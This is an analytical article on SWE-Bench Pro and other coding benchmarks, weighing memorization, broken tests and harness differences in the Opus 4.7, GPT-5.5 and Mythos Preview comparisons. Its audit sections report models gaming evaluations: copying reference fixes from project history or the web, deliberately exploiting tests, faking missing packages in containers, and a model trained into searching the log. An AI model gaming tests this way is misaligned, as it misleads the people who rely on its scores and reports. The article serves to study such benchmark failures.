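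The license may discourage a developer from using the code, but anyone can still download it. The fixes are also in the projects' public histories, and people copy and discuss them elsewhere. *AgentSeal*, an audit of how widely the tasks and their reference fixes are available, cautions that public availability makes contamination possible but doesn't prove memorization.

Scale AI has two more sets of tasks that are private, one from other copyleft projects and one from startups' proprietary code. Models scored lower on the startups' code, which Scale AI takes as a sign that they are worse at problems they haven't seen. That code could also be harder to work with, so the drop doesn't measure memorization. OpenAI's row is for the public set, where the license is the main protection.

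The tasks also require longer changes than those in Verified. Deng and colleagues report that the reference fixes in SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two lines. A long fix is harder to memorize, and copying it is easier to detect, because two programmers can easily write the same one-line fix by coincidence but are very unlikely to write the same hundred lines.

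Scale AI also hired people to write new problem descriptions and tests. Those descriptions can't be in the training data of a model trained before the benchmark came out, although the code changes they describe may well be.

### The two footnotes

Anthropic mentioned memorization first, when it launched Opus 4.7 on 16 April. In a footnote on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, it disclosed that its memorization screens had flagged some of the tasks. It added that without those tasks, "Opus 4.7's margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds."

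A week later, OpenAI wrote in a one-sentence footnote that labs had noted "evidence of memorization" on this evaluation. It did not name the labs or say which models the evidence concerned. The asterisk is next to the name of the test, so the warning applies to every score in the row, including GPT-5.5's. OpenAI did not claim that only Opus 4.7 was under suspicion, though a reader might infer that from seeing the warning in a row that Opus 4.7 leads.

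| | Anthropic's footnote | OpenAI's footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
| Models named | Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 | None |
| Which tasks showed signs of memorization | Not stated | Not stated |
| Opus 4.7's score without those tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result of a screen on GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's claim is also vague. Opus 4.7 led Opus 4.6 by 10.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic could still say that the lead "holds" if it fell to eight points without the flagged tasks. The claim also concerns only the lead over Opus 4.6, not the comparison with GPT-5.5, which came out a week after the footnote.

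Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, notes that OpenAI flagged the problem but published no analysis with the suspect tasks removed. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticizes both companies for what they left out and concludes that Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 is "NOT real". The missing figures make the size of the lead uncertain, but they don't show that it is zero.

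Kan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI left SWE-Bench Pro out of its summary table because GPT-5.5 had lost. Doubts about memorization could also explain the omission, but OpenAI cited GPT-5.5's score in the main text without mentioning them and included a warning only under the detailed table.

### Anthropic's screen

Anthropic's footnote doesn't explain how the screens work. Nine days earlier, however, the company had described one in the system card for Mythos Preview.

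An AI auditor scores each patch, the set of code changes a model submits, for the likelihood that the model copied the reference fix. A separate rule checks for copied comments. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect how the program runs, so a model that works out its own solution has little reason to write the same ones as the original developer.

Anthropic then chooses a threshold and removes a task for all the models if any model's attempt scores above it. Suppose the auditor gives Mythos Preview's patch for a task a 0.8 and Opus 4.6's patch a 0.2. At a threshold of 0.7, the task is removed for both models, even though Opus 4.6's patch wasn't suspicious. At 0.9, it stays in for both. Removing the task only for Mythos Preview would mean testing the two models on different sets of tasks.

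Finally, Anthropic recalculates the scores at every threshold. A low threshold removes many original solutions along with the copied ones, while a high threshold leaves more copied solutions in. If one model leads at every threshold, its lead doesn't depend on which threshold Anthropic chose.

At 0.7, the screen removed 8–15% of the tasks in the SWE-bench tests, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-Bench Pro that lead had been 24.4 points, so at least 20.9 remained. If the screen had removed 15% of SWE-Bench Pro (110 tasks), and Mythos Preview had solved all of them and Opus 4.6 none, the lead would have fallen to about 11 points. The much smaller drop is good evidence that the kind of copying the screen can detect doesn't explain most of the lead.

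The screen can miss memorization that leaves no trace in the patch, such as GPT-5.2's memory of `edit_only`. A model could recall the parameter's name, write the rest of the code itself and submit a patch that looks nothing like the reference fix, even though it would have failed without that memory.

The memorization screen can also flag solutions a model worked out itself. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions specify the functions to write, so any two correct solutions will have much in common, and the auditor has to judge how much similarity the instructions alone would produce. A model that looks up the answer instead of recalling it can trigger the screen too.

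Anthropic acknowledges in the card that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks. These tasks matter most to a comparison because a weaker model usually fails them. If only the stronger model has memorized one, its lead grows by one task, while an easy task that both models have memorized doesn't change the gap.

The results for two Claude models are of little use for comparing Claude with GPT-5.5. Successive models from one company probably share much of their training data, so much of the effect of memorization may cancel out when their scores are compared. OpenAI and Anthropic collect their data separately, so one company's model could have memorized many more of these fixes than the other's. Anthropic's screen can't be used to determine which model memorized more, because it compared only Claude models.

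### How much memorization would erase the lead

Opus 4.7 solved about 42 more tasks than GPT-5.5. Let a be the number of tasks that Opus 4.7 passed only because it had memorized something, and b the same number for GPT-5.5. Without memorization, the lead would be

lead in tasks = 42 − (a − b)

If GPT-5.5 had no memorized passes, 42 of Opus 4.7's 470 passes (9%) would have to be memorized to erase its lead. If GPT-5.5 had 20, that number would rise to 62. If both models had the same number, the lead would stay at 42, and if GPT-5.5 had more, the published scores would understate Opus 4.7's lead.

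Memorizing a fix doesn't always change the result, because the model might have solved the task anyway. The larger the share of its memorized tasks that Opus 4.7 could have solved without memorization, the more tasks it must have memorized for memorization to explain its whole lead over GPT-5.5. The table assumes that GPT-5.5 gained nothing from memorization.

| Share of its memorized tasks that Opus 4.7 could have solved anyway | Memorized passes needed to erase the lead | Share of Opus 4.7's 470 passes |
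|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 9% |
| 30% | 60 | 13% |
| 60% | 105 | 22% |

The last row is close to Opus 4.7's overall pass rate, so it is a reasonable guess if the memorized tasks are about as hard as the rest. If most of them are hard, which Anthropic thinks is possible for Mythos Preview, the first two rows are more realistic.

These numbers are not out of reach. Applied to SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, the 8–15% that the screen removed at 0.7 would be 58 to 110 tasks. The effect on Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 would depend on how GPT-5.5 had done on the same tasks. Suppose that Opus 4.7 had solved all of the removed tasks and GPT-5.5 had solved its usual 58.6% of them:

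- With 58 tasks removed, Opus 4.7 would have 412 of the remaining 673, or 61.2%. Its lead would shrink to 2.6 points.
- With 110 removed, it would have 360 of 621, or 58.0%, and GPT-5.5 would be slightly ahead.

But if GPT-5.5 had also solved all 110, its score would fall to 51.2% and Opus 4.7's lead would grow to 6.8 points. Such a screen could therefore either erase the lead or enlarge it.

The Mythos Preview results suggest a more moderate guess. If a screen cut Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points, the most that Mythos Preview lost against Opus 4.6 at 0.7, Opus 4.7 would still lead by 2.2 points. That is less than one standard error on this test, too little to be good evidence that Opus 4.7 was the better model. Even a much smaller correction would matter, because the published lead is 2.2 standard errors and removing about five passes that Opus 4.7 got through memorization would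 bring it below two.

Differences in set-up could have had a larger effect than any of this. When CAIS ran the previous pair of models in a single harness, the gap between them moved by more than ten points and the order reversed. Kan and colleagues say that both companies use their own closed harnesses for their published scores, so the 5.7-point gap includes any effect of different harnesses as well as of memorization.

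Testing for memorization would be fairly simple. The reference fixes for the 731 tasks are public, so anyone with both models' patches could run the same screen on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, remove the same tasks for both, and publish the new scores.

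## Later audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro is meaningful only if the hidden tests accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, and if the models wrote their own solutions. Between May and November 2026, several groups checked one or both of these conditions. They found faults in a large share of the tasks and found that some models, including Opus 4.7, had copied the reference fix during the evaluation.

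### Datacurve's sample

The startup Datacurve published its audit in the last week of May, alongside its own coding test, DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 runs. An AI judge read each run's record and finished patch and decided whether the patch solved the task. VentureBeat reported that, measured against the judge's decisions, SWE-Bench Pro's checker accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

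These percentages must be shares of all runs, because they add up to the roughly one-third of runs on which the judge and checker disagreed. A checker that failed 24% of the correct solutions and passed 8.5% of the wrong ones would be wrong on at most 24% of runs overall. The checker's error rates are therefore higher than the percentages suggest. If it passed half of all runs, for example, then by the judge's count 17% of those passes were wrong, and the checker failed 37% of the correct solutions.

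One of the rejected runs failed because the hidden tests import a small function named `parseRpmQfLine`, which was missing from Scale AI's list of required names. The agent had written the same logic without a separate function. Correct solutions to the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified failed for the same reason.

*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026), a commentary on the audit, points out that nobody has independently calibrated the judge. If the judge prefers certain styles of code, the 24% figure could be well off. The same judge disagreed with DeepSWE's checker on only 1.4% of runs, so it doesn't disagree with every checker at a high rate. But Datacurve wrote that checker and used AI models to find its blind spots before release, which may account for some of the agreement. The audit also sampled only 4% of the 731 public tasks. Datacurve published its labels and run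 records, so others can check them.

### Answer lookup in practice

A SWE-Bench Pro container includes the project's version history, a log of the changes its developers made. In the original containers, this log continues past the point where the task starts, so it includes the reference fix. Datacurve's judge found that Opus 4.7 had searched the log for the fix and pasted it into its own patch in more than 12% of its runs. Such runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. Gemini models looked up the fix in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

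Datacurve reviewed about 90 runs per model, so the figure for Opus 4.7 comes from about 11 runs out of some 60 passes. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%. The real uncertainty is larger, because three runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Datacurve found no cases in about 90 GPT-5.5 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

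OpenAI's footnote warned that models may have memorized answers, whereas Datacurve found them looking answers up, so the finding doesn't confirm the warning. It also doesn't explain Anthropic's 64.3%, because Datacurve ran the models itself and nobody has shown that Anthropic's run left the history accessible. VentureBeat's article includes no reply from Anthropic. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 public report of the leak, so Anthropic could have closed it before testing Opus 4.7.

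Results from CAIS suggest that Anthropic's scores for earlier models didn't depend much on lookup. CAIS replaced each project's history with a single entry, restored the original only for grading, and blocked five GitHub addresses. Opus 4.6 then scored 3.3 points higher than Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with Anthropic's 51.6%. If a quarter of Opus 4.6's published passes had been copies, its score should have dropped. But CAIS also used a different harness and time limit, which could have raised scores enough to hide a loss. CAIS's comparison with the developers' own figures doesn't include Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

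*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Amazon's cloud division, measured the effect of the leak more directly. When the team removed the later history, Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3. A GPT model therefore seems to have benefited too, although Datacurve had caught none using the leak.

Claude isn't the only model that has done this. Poolside, which builds coding models, noticed that one of its models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had jumped 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to the same history leak. Training rewarded the model for passing the tests, and searching the log was an easy way to pass. After Poolside closed the leak, it found the model using other shortcuts.

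Later models looked up fixes far more often. Jain reports that Opus 4.8, at max effort, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. It usually found the fix on the web and far less often in the project's history, so hiding the history alone would not have stopped most of these lookups. Jain's employer, Cursor, sells a competing coding model.

In September, Scale AI examined passing runs on its own benchmark (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). It counted a task against a model if the model had deliberately exploited the test in any passing attempt. On 49 tasks that all the Claude models in the comparison had passed, Opus 4.7 exploited the test on about a quarter. In a similar comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 exploited the test on almost no tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on about two-thirds. There is no matching figure for GPT-5.5.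 Test conditions varied between models, so these numbers can't be used to rank the two companies, but they are consistent with Datacurve's finding that Opus 4.7 looked up answers when it could.

Removing the copied passes from a score would overcorrect, because a model can sometimes solve a task without copying. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, the task was to make Ansible, a program for managing servers, choose a usable language setting. Opus 4.7 found the developers' fix in the history and copied it. When it tried again without the later history, it wrote its own solution and passed.

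Leaks can be difficult to remove completely. On another task, Luo and colleagues removed the fix from the repository's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. A model found it in one of seven new attempts.

### DeepSWE

Datacurve built DeepSWE to avoid these problems. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. People wrote the reference solutions for the benchmark and didn't submit them to the projects, so no model could have memorized them before the release. The container holds only the starting version of the code. The instructions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, but the solutions add an average of 668 lines, more than five times as many. The hidden tests check what the program does and accept different ways of writing it.

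GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 56% and Opus 4.7 54%. With 113 tasks, chance alone makes each score uncertain by eight or nine points in either direction. The 16-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 has a standard error of 6.4 points, by the formula used earlier for the launch scores. The gap is 2.5 standard errors, slightly stronger evidence than Opus 4.7's lead on SWE-Bench Pro, which was 2.2 standard errors.

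The run records offer a partial explanation. Claude models missed stated requirements more often than any other model family. When an instruction asked for the same feature in two parallel forms, they often built one and left out the other. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest requirements of any configuration. This advantage may matter less on SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions spell out much more of the work, so the two tests could rank the models differently without either being wrong.

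All models worked in mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line. OpenAI and Anthropic each train their models on their own editing tool, and the lack of these tools may hurt one company's models more than the other's. Datacurve compared mini-SWE-agent with the companies' own harnesses and found no disadvantage, but the comparison covered only three models and ten tasks.

Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the attention a reshuffled leaderboard brings. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* quotes a commenter who suspected Datacurve of planning to sell training data to developers who wanted better scores. Scale AI has a commercial interest too, since it provides evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

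Others have since reproduced part of the result. Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE in their own harness and matched or exceeded the published score, but they didn't run Opus 4.7. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the project history. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It had scored 31 on the hard SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Artificial Analysis previously used. The rise implies a score of about 64 on DeepSWE, six points below Datacurve's figure.

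DeepSWE's checker may also be less reliable than Datacurve's figures suggest. Datacurve's judge found that the checker had wrongly accepted a solution in 0.3% of runs. Rajan examined 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, which he considers a lower bound. He counted a solution as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement and three AI reviews agreed that this made it wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it checked. TestJack writes new tests for requirements that a solution may violate and keeps those that the reference solution passes. The two audits also covered different models and runs, but their results are so far apart that the true error rate remains very uncertain.

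DeepSWE was in the index for four months. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that the company replaced it in October with FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change.

### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July, less than five months after making it and the day before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the retraction date.

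OpenAI first used an automated filter to check each task's instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents that could access the code and run the tests then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and based on their verdicts, 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the 731. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any faults in them.

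OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- tests that demand a particular implementation the instruction doesn't ask for
- instructions that leave out something the tests require
- instructions that contradict the tests or point toward the wrong behavior
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes.

In one task with a contradictory instruction, the model has to convert entries in a book's table of contents to text. The instruction's example begins with one space, but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the example exactly fails.

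The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because its model had trailed Anthropic's on this test in April, but a faulty task doesn't necessarily favor either company. If both models fail a task because no correct solution can pass, or both pass because it accepts almost any attempt, the task makes the gap between them look smaller. For example, if neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 had passed any of the 200 broken tasks, all their passes would have come from the other 531. Opus 4.7 would have solved 88.5% of those and GPT-5.5 80.6%, a lead of 7.9 points instead of 5.7.

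Some models pass broken tasks. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score on the benchmark was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. A model that solved all 531 sound tasks would still need to pass 56 broken ones to reach that total. This is possible because some broken tasks accept incomplete work and others reject only some correct solutions. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing the developer's choices, remembering them or looking them up.

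Such passes could account for Opus 4.7's whole lead. If Opus 4.7 had passed 60 of the 200 broken tasks and GPT-5.5 had passed 18, each would have passed 410 of the sound ones. These numbers are invented. Outsiders can't tell how close they are to the real ones without a list of the tasks each model solved.

### The repaired versions

Two groups then repaired the benchmark. One produced SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Dan and colleagues say blocks websites that host code, hides leftover test files and revises 102 tasks. With the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes.

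In October, Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 with Reflection AI, after repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was in the grading software or the test environment, which Scale AI often fixed by running fewer unrelated tests. In many of these tasks, correct solutions were already graded properly most of the time.

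Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that AI agents had flagged. They could correct a task's instructions, but they didn't change its tests to match the instructions. After each correction, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the corrected instructions. Scale AI kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

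In one repaired task, the program must list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. The agents did this and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample" because the reference fix drops the ".app" ending. No configuration had solved the task before the repair, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it once the instruction mentioned the ending.

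The old checker also failed some correct solutions because they updated a file of test data, which prevented it from installing its own version of that file. Opus 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way. A fault like this can favor one company over another, because it penalizes models that keep test data up to date. Opus 4.7 may also have lost some passes.

V2 also guards against agents looking up the fix. During a run, the agent can connect only to its model's server, and the project history no longer contains the fix. V2 grades the finished patch in a separate, clean container because some agents had faked missing software packages in their own container to pass.

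Opus 5 scored 99.4% on V2, failing four of the 642 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%. The published results don't include GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so they don't correct the April comparison. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't address memorization.

Wrong solutions can still pass V2. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass the tests on 100 of its tasks without solving them, once with only the information an agent normally gets and once with the hidden tests in view. It succeeded on 23. One task was to write a program that rewrites search queries, and the model submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests with their answers. Another called for a security option that rejects unsafe arguments, and the model's version rejected only the two used in the tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan has another test that the reference fix passes and the false solution fails. Because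 the model was cheating deliberately, the result doesn't show how often models submit such work when they are trying to solve the task.

### The effect on Opus 4.7's lead

Lookup is the only problem in these audits that counts specifically against Opus 4.7. If Anthropic's run prevented lookup, the audits give no reason to discount any of the model's 470 passes for it. If the run left the history open and Opus 4.7 behaved as it did in Datacurve's sample, about 85 of the passes were copied.

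Opus 4.7 would have solved some of those tasks anyway. While working on V2, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them and failed the rest, about a third. The table applies this rate and others to Opus 4.7, and assumes that GPT-5.5 copied nothing.

| Assumption about Anthropic's run | Passes Opus 4.7 would lose | Resulting lead |
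|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 0 | Opus 4.7 by 42 tasks (5.7 points) |
| 18% of passes copied, a third of them lost without lookup | 28 | Opus 4.7 by 14 tasks (1.9 points) |
| 18% copied, half of them lost | 42 | None |
| 18% copied, all of them lost | 85 | GPT-5.5 by 43 tasks (5.9 points) |

The measurements by Gupta and colleagues lead to a similar estimate. If an open history raised Opus 4.7's score by 3.6 points more than GPT-5.5's, as it did for their predecessors, Opus 4.7's lead would shrink to 2.1 points without it. Both this and the 1.9 points in the table are less than one standard error.

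CAIS's results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 make the first row more plausible than Datacurve's 18% might suggest, though both models are older. Anthropic could largely settle the question by disclosing whether its containers included the later history and whether the agent could reach the web. OpenAI would have to disclose the same about GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.4 also lost points when the history was removed.

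The broken tasks affect both models' scores and could have either widened or narrowed the gap between them. With a list of the tasks each model solved, anyone could exclude the 89 tasks that Scale AI removed and recalculate the gap without rerunning either model. Both models would need to be rerun on the tasks that Scale AI repaired, because a changed instruction can lead to a different solution.

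## R&D World's comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.7, was Anthropic's strongest model in April, but neither company had published a test of GPT-5.5 against it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview predates GPT-5.5 and compares the model mainly with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the day GPT-5.5 launched, Buntz compared it with Mythos Preview for R&D World, using scores the two companies had already published.

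### Nine rows from two documents

Buntz found nine benchmark rows that appear in both companies' documents. Each row compares Anthropic's run of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's run of GPT-5.5, because Buntz ran no tests himself. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8 | 58.6 | – | Mythos Preview leads |
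| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82 | 82.7 | – | Tie |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.5 | 93.6 | – | Tie |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | Mythos Preview leads |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 52.2 | 57.2 | Mythos Preview leads |
| BrowseComp | 86.9 | 84.4 | 90.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro leads |
| CyberGym | 83 | 81.8 | – | Mythos Preview leads |
| OSWorld-Verified | 79.6 | 78.7 | – | Mythos Preview leads |
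| GraphWalks BFS | 80.0 (256K to 1M tokens) | 45.4 (1M); 73.7 (256K) | – | Mythos Preview leads |

He concluded that Mythos Preview led on six rows, that two were effectively tied and that GPT-5.5 Pro led on BrowseComp. He also warned that comparisons between the two models were imprecise.

The leader on BrowseComp depends on whether the comparison includes GPT-5.5 Pro. Standard GPT-5.5 scored 2.5 points lower than Mythos Preview. Without Pro, Mythos Preview has the higher score on eight of the nine rows, and GPT-5.5 leads only on Terminal-Bench, by 0.7 points. Including Pro is arguably reasonable because its price per token is much closer to Mythos Preview's than standard GPT-5.5's is.

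The nine rows are also not a balanced sample of what the models can do, since each company chose which tests to publish. They include no mathematics competition and no office work. Anthropic reported 97.6% for Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, while OpenAI reported FrontierMath, and neither published a score on the other's test. Buntz left out one row that both companies reported, the "parents" version of GraphWalks. GPT-5.5 scored 90.1% on it at 256,000 tokens and 58.5% at a million, while Mythos Preview scored 97.7% over the combined lengths.

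### Which gaps are larger than chance

Buntz's threshold for a lead varied. He called a 0.9-point gap on GPQA Diamond a tie, but counted gaps of 0.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and 1.2 points on CyberGym as leads for Mythos Preview. In the same article, he called the 0.7-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified a tie.

The standard error gives a more consistent threshold. For CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, the formula used earlier for the launch scores gives

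SE = √[ 0.830 × 0.170/1507 + 0.818 × 0.182/1507 ] = 0.014

or 1.4 points, slightly more than the gap itself. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 tasks, it gives

SE = √[ 0.820 × 0.180/89 + 0.827 × 0.173/89 ] = 0.057

or 5.7 points, eight times the gap. GPT-5.5's lead of 0.7 points there is less than one task. The next table repeats the calculation for the other rows, assuming that both companies used every question. It omits GraphWalks, whose score is not a share of tasks solved.

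| Test | Tasks | Leader | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | Mythos Preview | 15.4 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | Mythos Preview | 12.5 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Mythos Preview | 19.2 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| BrowseComp, against Pro | 1,266 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
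| BrowseComp, against GPT-5.5 | 1,266 | Mythos Preview | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Mythos Preview | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Mythos Preview | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | Mythos Preview | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | GPT-5.5 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.1 |

The April scores produce four ties rather than two. Mythos Preview still leads in four rows, two of which use the same set of questions.

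As with the launch scores, the formula ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. This could matter on CyberGym, where the gap of about 18 tasks would reach two standard errors if the models had different results on only about 80 of the 1,507 tasks. But a change of harness parameters had moved Opus 4.6's score by 7.2 points, so a 1.2-point gap between two companies' runs is weak evidence that one model is better, even if chance didn't cause the gap.

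GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts usually get right and most other people don't. It no longer distinguishes between models of this strength. Anthropic's later and stronger Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, slightly below Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said in June that it planned to stop reporting scores on the test.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were roughly tied in April on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can edit documents, browse the web and manage files on a Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard. In June, Anthropic reported that it had fixed a bug in its zoom tool and raised the limit on how much the model could write per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model itself had not changed, but its score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, an increase more than six times the April gap. Mythos Preview now leads GPT-5.5 by 6.7 points, or 2.4 standard errors.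 OpenAI has not said what limits it used for GPT-5.5, so that score could also need a similar correction.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Mythos Preview's lead on Humanity's Last Exam without tools is the clearest of the nine results. The exam has expert-level questions from many academic subjects, some with images. In this version the model has no search engine, terminal or files that could contain a solution, so most of the harness differences that affect the other rows don't arise. The gap is also very large, at about 385 questions.

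The companies' setups still differed in reasoning effort and grading. Anthropic used max effort and OpenAI used xhigh, but more reasoning would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 graded Mythos Preview's answers, and OpenAI doesn't name its grader. A lenient grader would have had to accept hundreds of wrong answers to produce the whole gap.

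The answer key also has faults. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published in May on the blog Point Estimate, cites a report that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions have answers that conflict with peer-reviewed research. Errors in the key lower the score of a model that answers correctly and raise the score of one that has memorized the key. Neither company published a memorization check for this test. Still, the faults would have to lower GPT-5.5's score much more than Mythos Preview's to explain a 15-point difference.

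Scores with tools are harder to compare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, a tool for opening pages and a way to run code, and let it use up to three million tokens per question. It blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had Opus 4.6 check every transcript for signs that the model had found the answers online, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. OpenAI's announcement describes neither the tools nor any such precautions. Tools added 7.9 points to Mythos Preview's score, 10.8 to GPT-5.5's and 14.1 to GPT-5.5 Pro's, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro falls from 13.7 points without tools to 7.5 with them. OpenAI's highest published score with tools is 58.7%, from the older GPT-5.4 Pro, which is 6.0 points below Mythos Preview's.

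### SWE-Bench Pro

The largest clear gap in the table is also the one where copying is the greatest concern. Mythos Preview solved about 569 of the 731 tasks, 140 more than GPT-5.5. Even if GPT-5.5 gained nothing from memorization or answer lookup, a quarter of Mythos Preview's passes would have to depend on them to erase its lead. The audits suggest a smaller share. If Mythos Preview copied fixes as often as Opus 4.7 did in Datacurve's sample, and a third of those passes depended on lookup, removing them would lower its total by about 34 tasks and leave it 14 or 15 points ahead. The harness alone is also unlikely to explain the gap, since the largest shift CAIS found for the previous pair of models was just over ten points.

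*How good is Mythos?* nevertheless gives two reasons to distrust Anthropic's memorization screen. It measures the curves in Anthropic's chart and finds a median memorization probability of 42% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 35% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI designed Pro to be harder to memorize, so either Mythos Preview had seen more of the solutions than expected or the AI auditor's probabilities are unreliable. The chart also implies that Mythos Preview scored 84.8% with no tasks removed, seven points above the 77.8% Anthropic reports everywhere else. Mythos Preview probably still leads, but the 19.2-point margin is unreliable.

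### Why the GraphWalks row is soft

GraphWalks, an OpenAI test, fills the model's context with a list of links between points that have meaningless code names. In the BFS (breadth-first search) version, the model has to list the points a given number of steps from a starting point.

Buntz set Mythos Preview's 80.0% against GPT-5.5's 45.4% and called the comparison soft. The first figure combines texts of 256,000 and a million tokens, while the second covers only the longer ones. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 later gave separate scores:

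| Text length | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 tokens | 85.7 | 73.7 | 12.0 |
| 1 million tokens | 74.3 | 45.4 | 28.9 |
| Average of the two | 80.0 | 59.6 | 20.4 |

The average for Mythos Preview equals the combined score Anthropic published in April. Averaging GPT-5.5's scores the same way cuts the lead from 34.6 points to about 20.

The changes Anthropic made to the scoring and the wording, mentioned earlier for Opus 4.7, also complicate the comparison. The test uses an F1 score, which falls if the model leaves out correct points or adds wrong ones:

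F1 = 2 × correct points listed / (points listed + points in the right answer)

Suppose three points are one step from the start, five are two steps away, and the correct answer is those five. A model that interprets the question as "up to two steps" lists all eight and scores 2 × 5 / (8 + 5), or 0.77, although it searched the network perfectly. Anthropic's rewording prevents this misreading, but OpenAI may have used the original wording.

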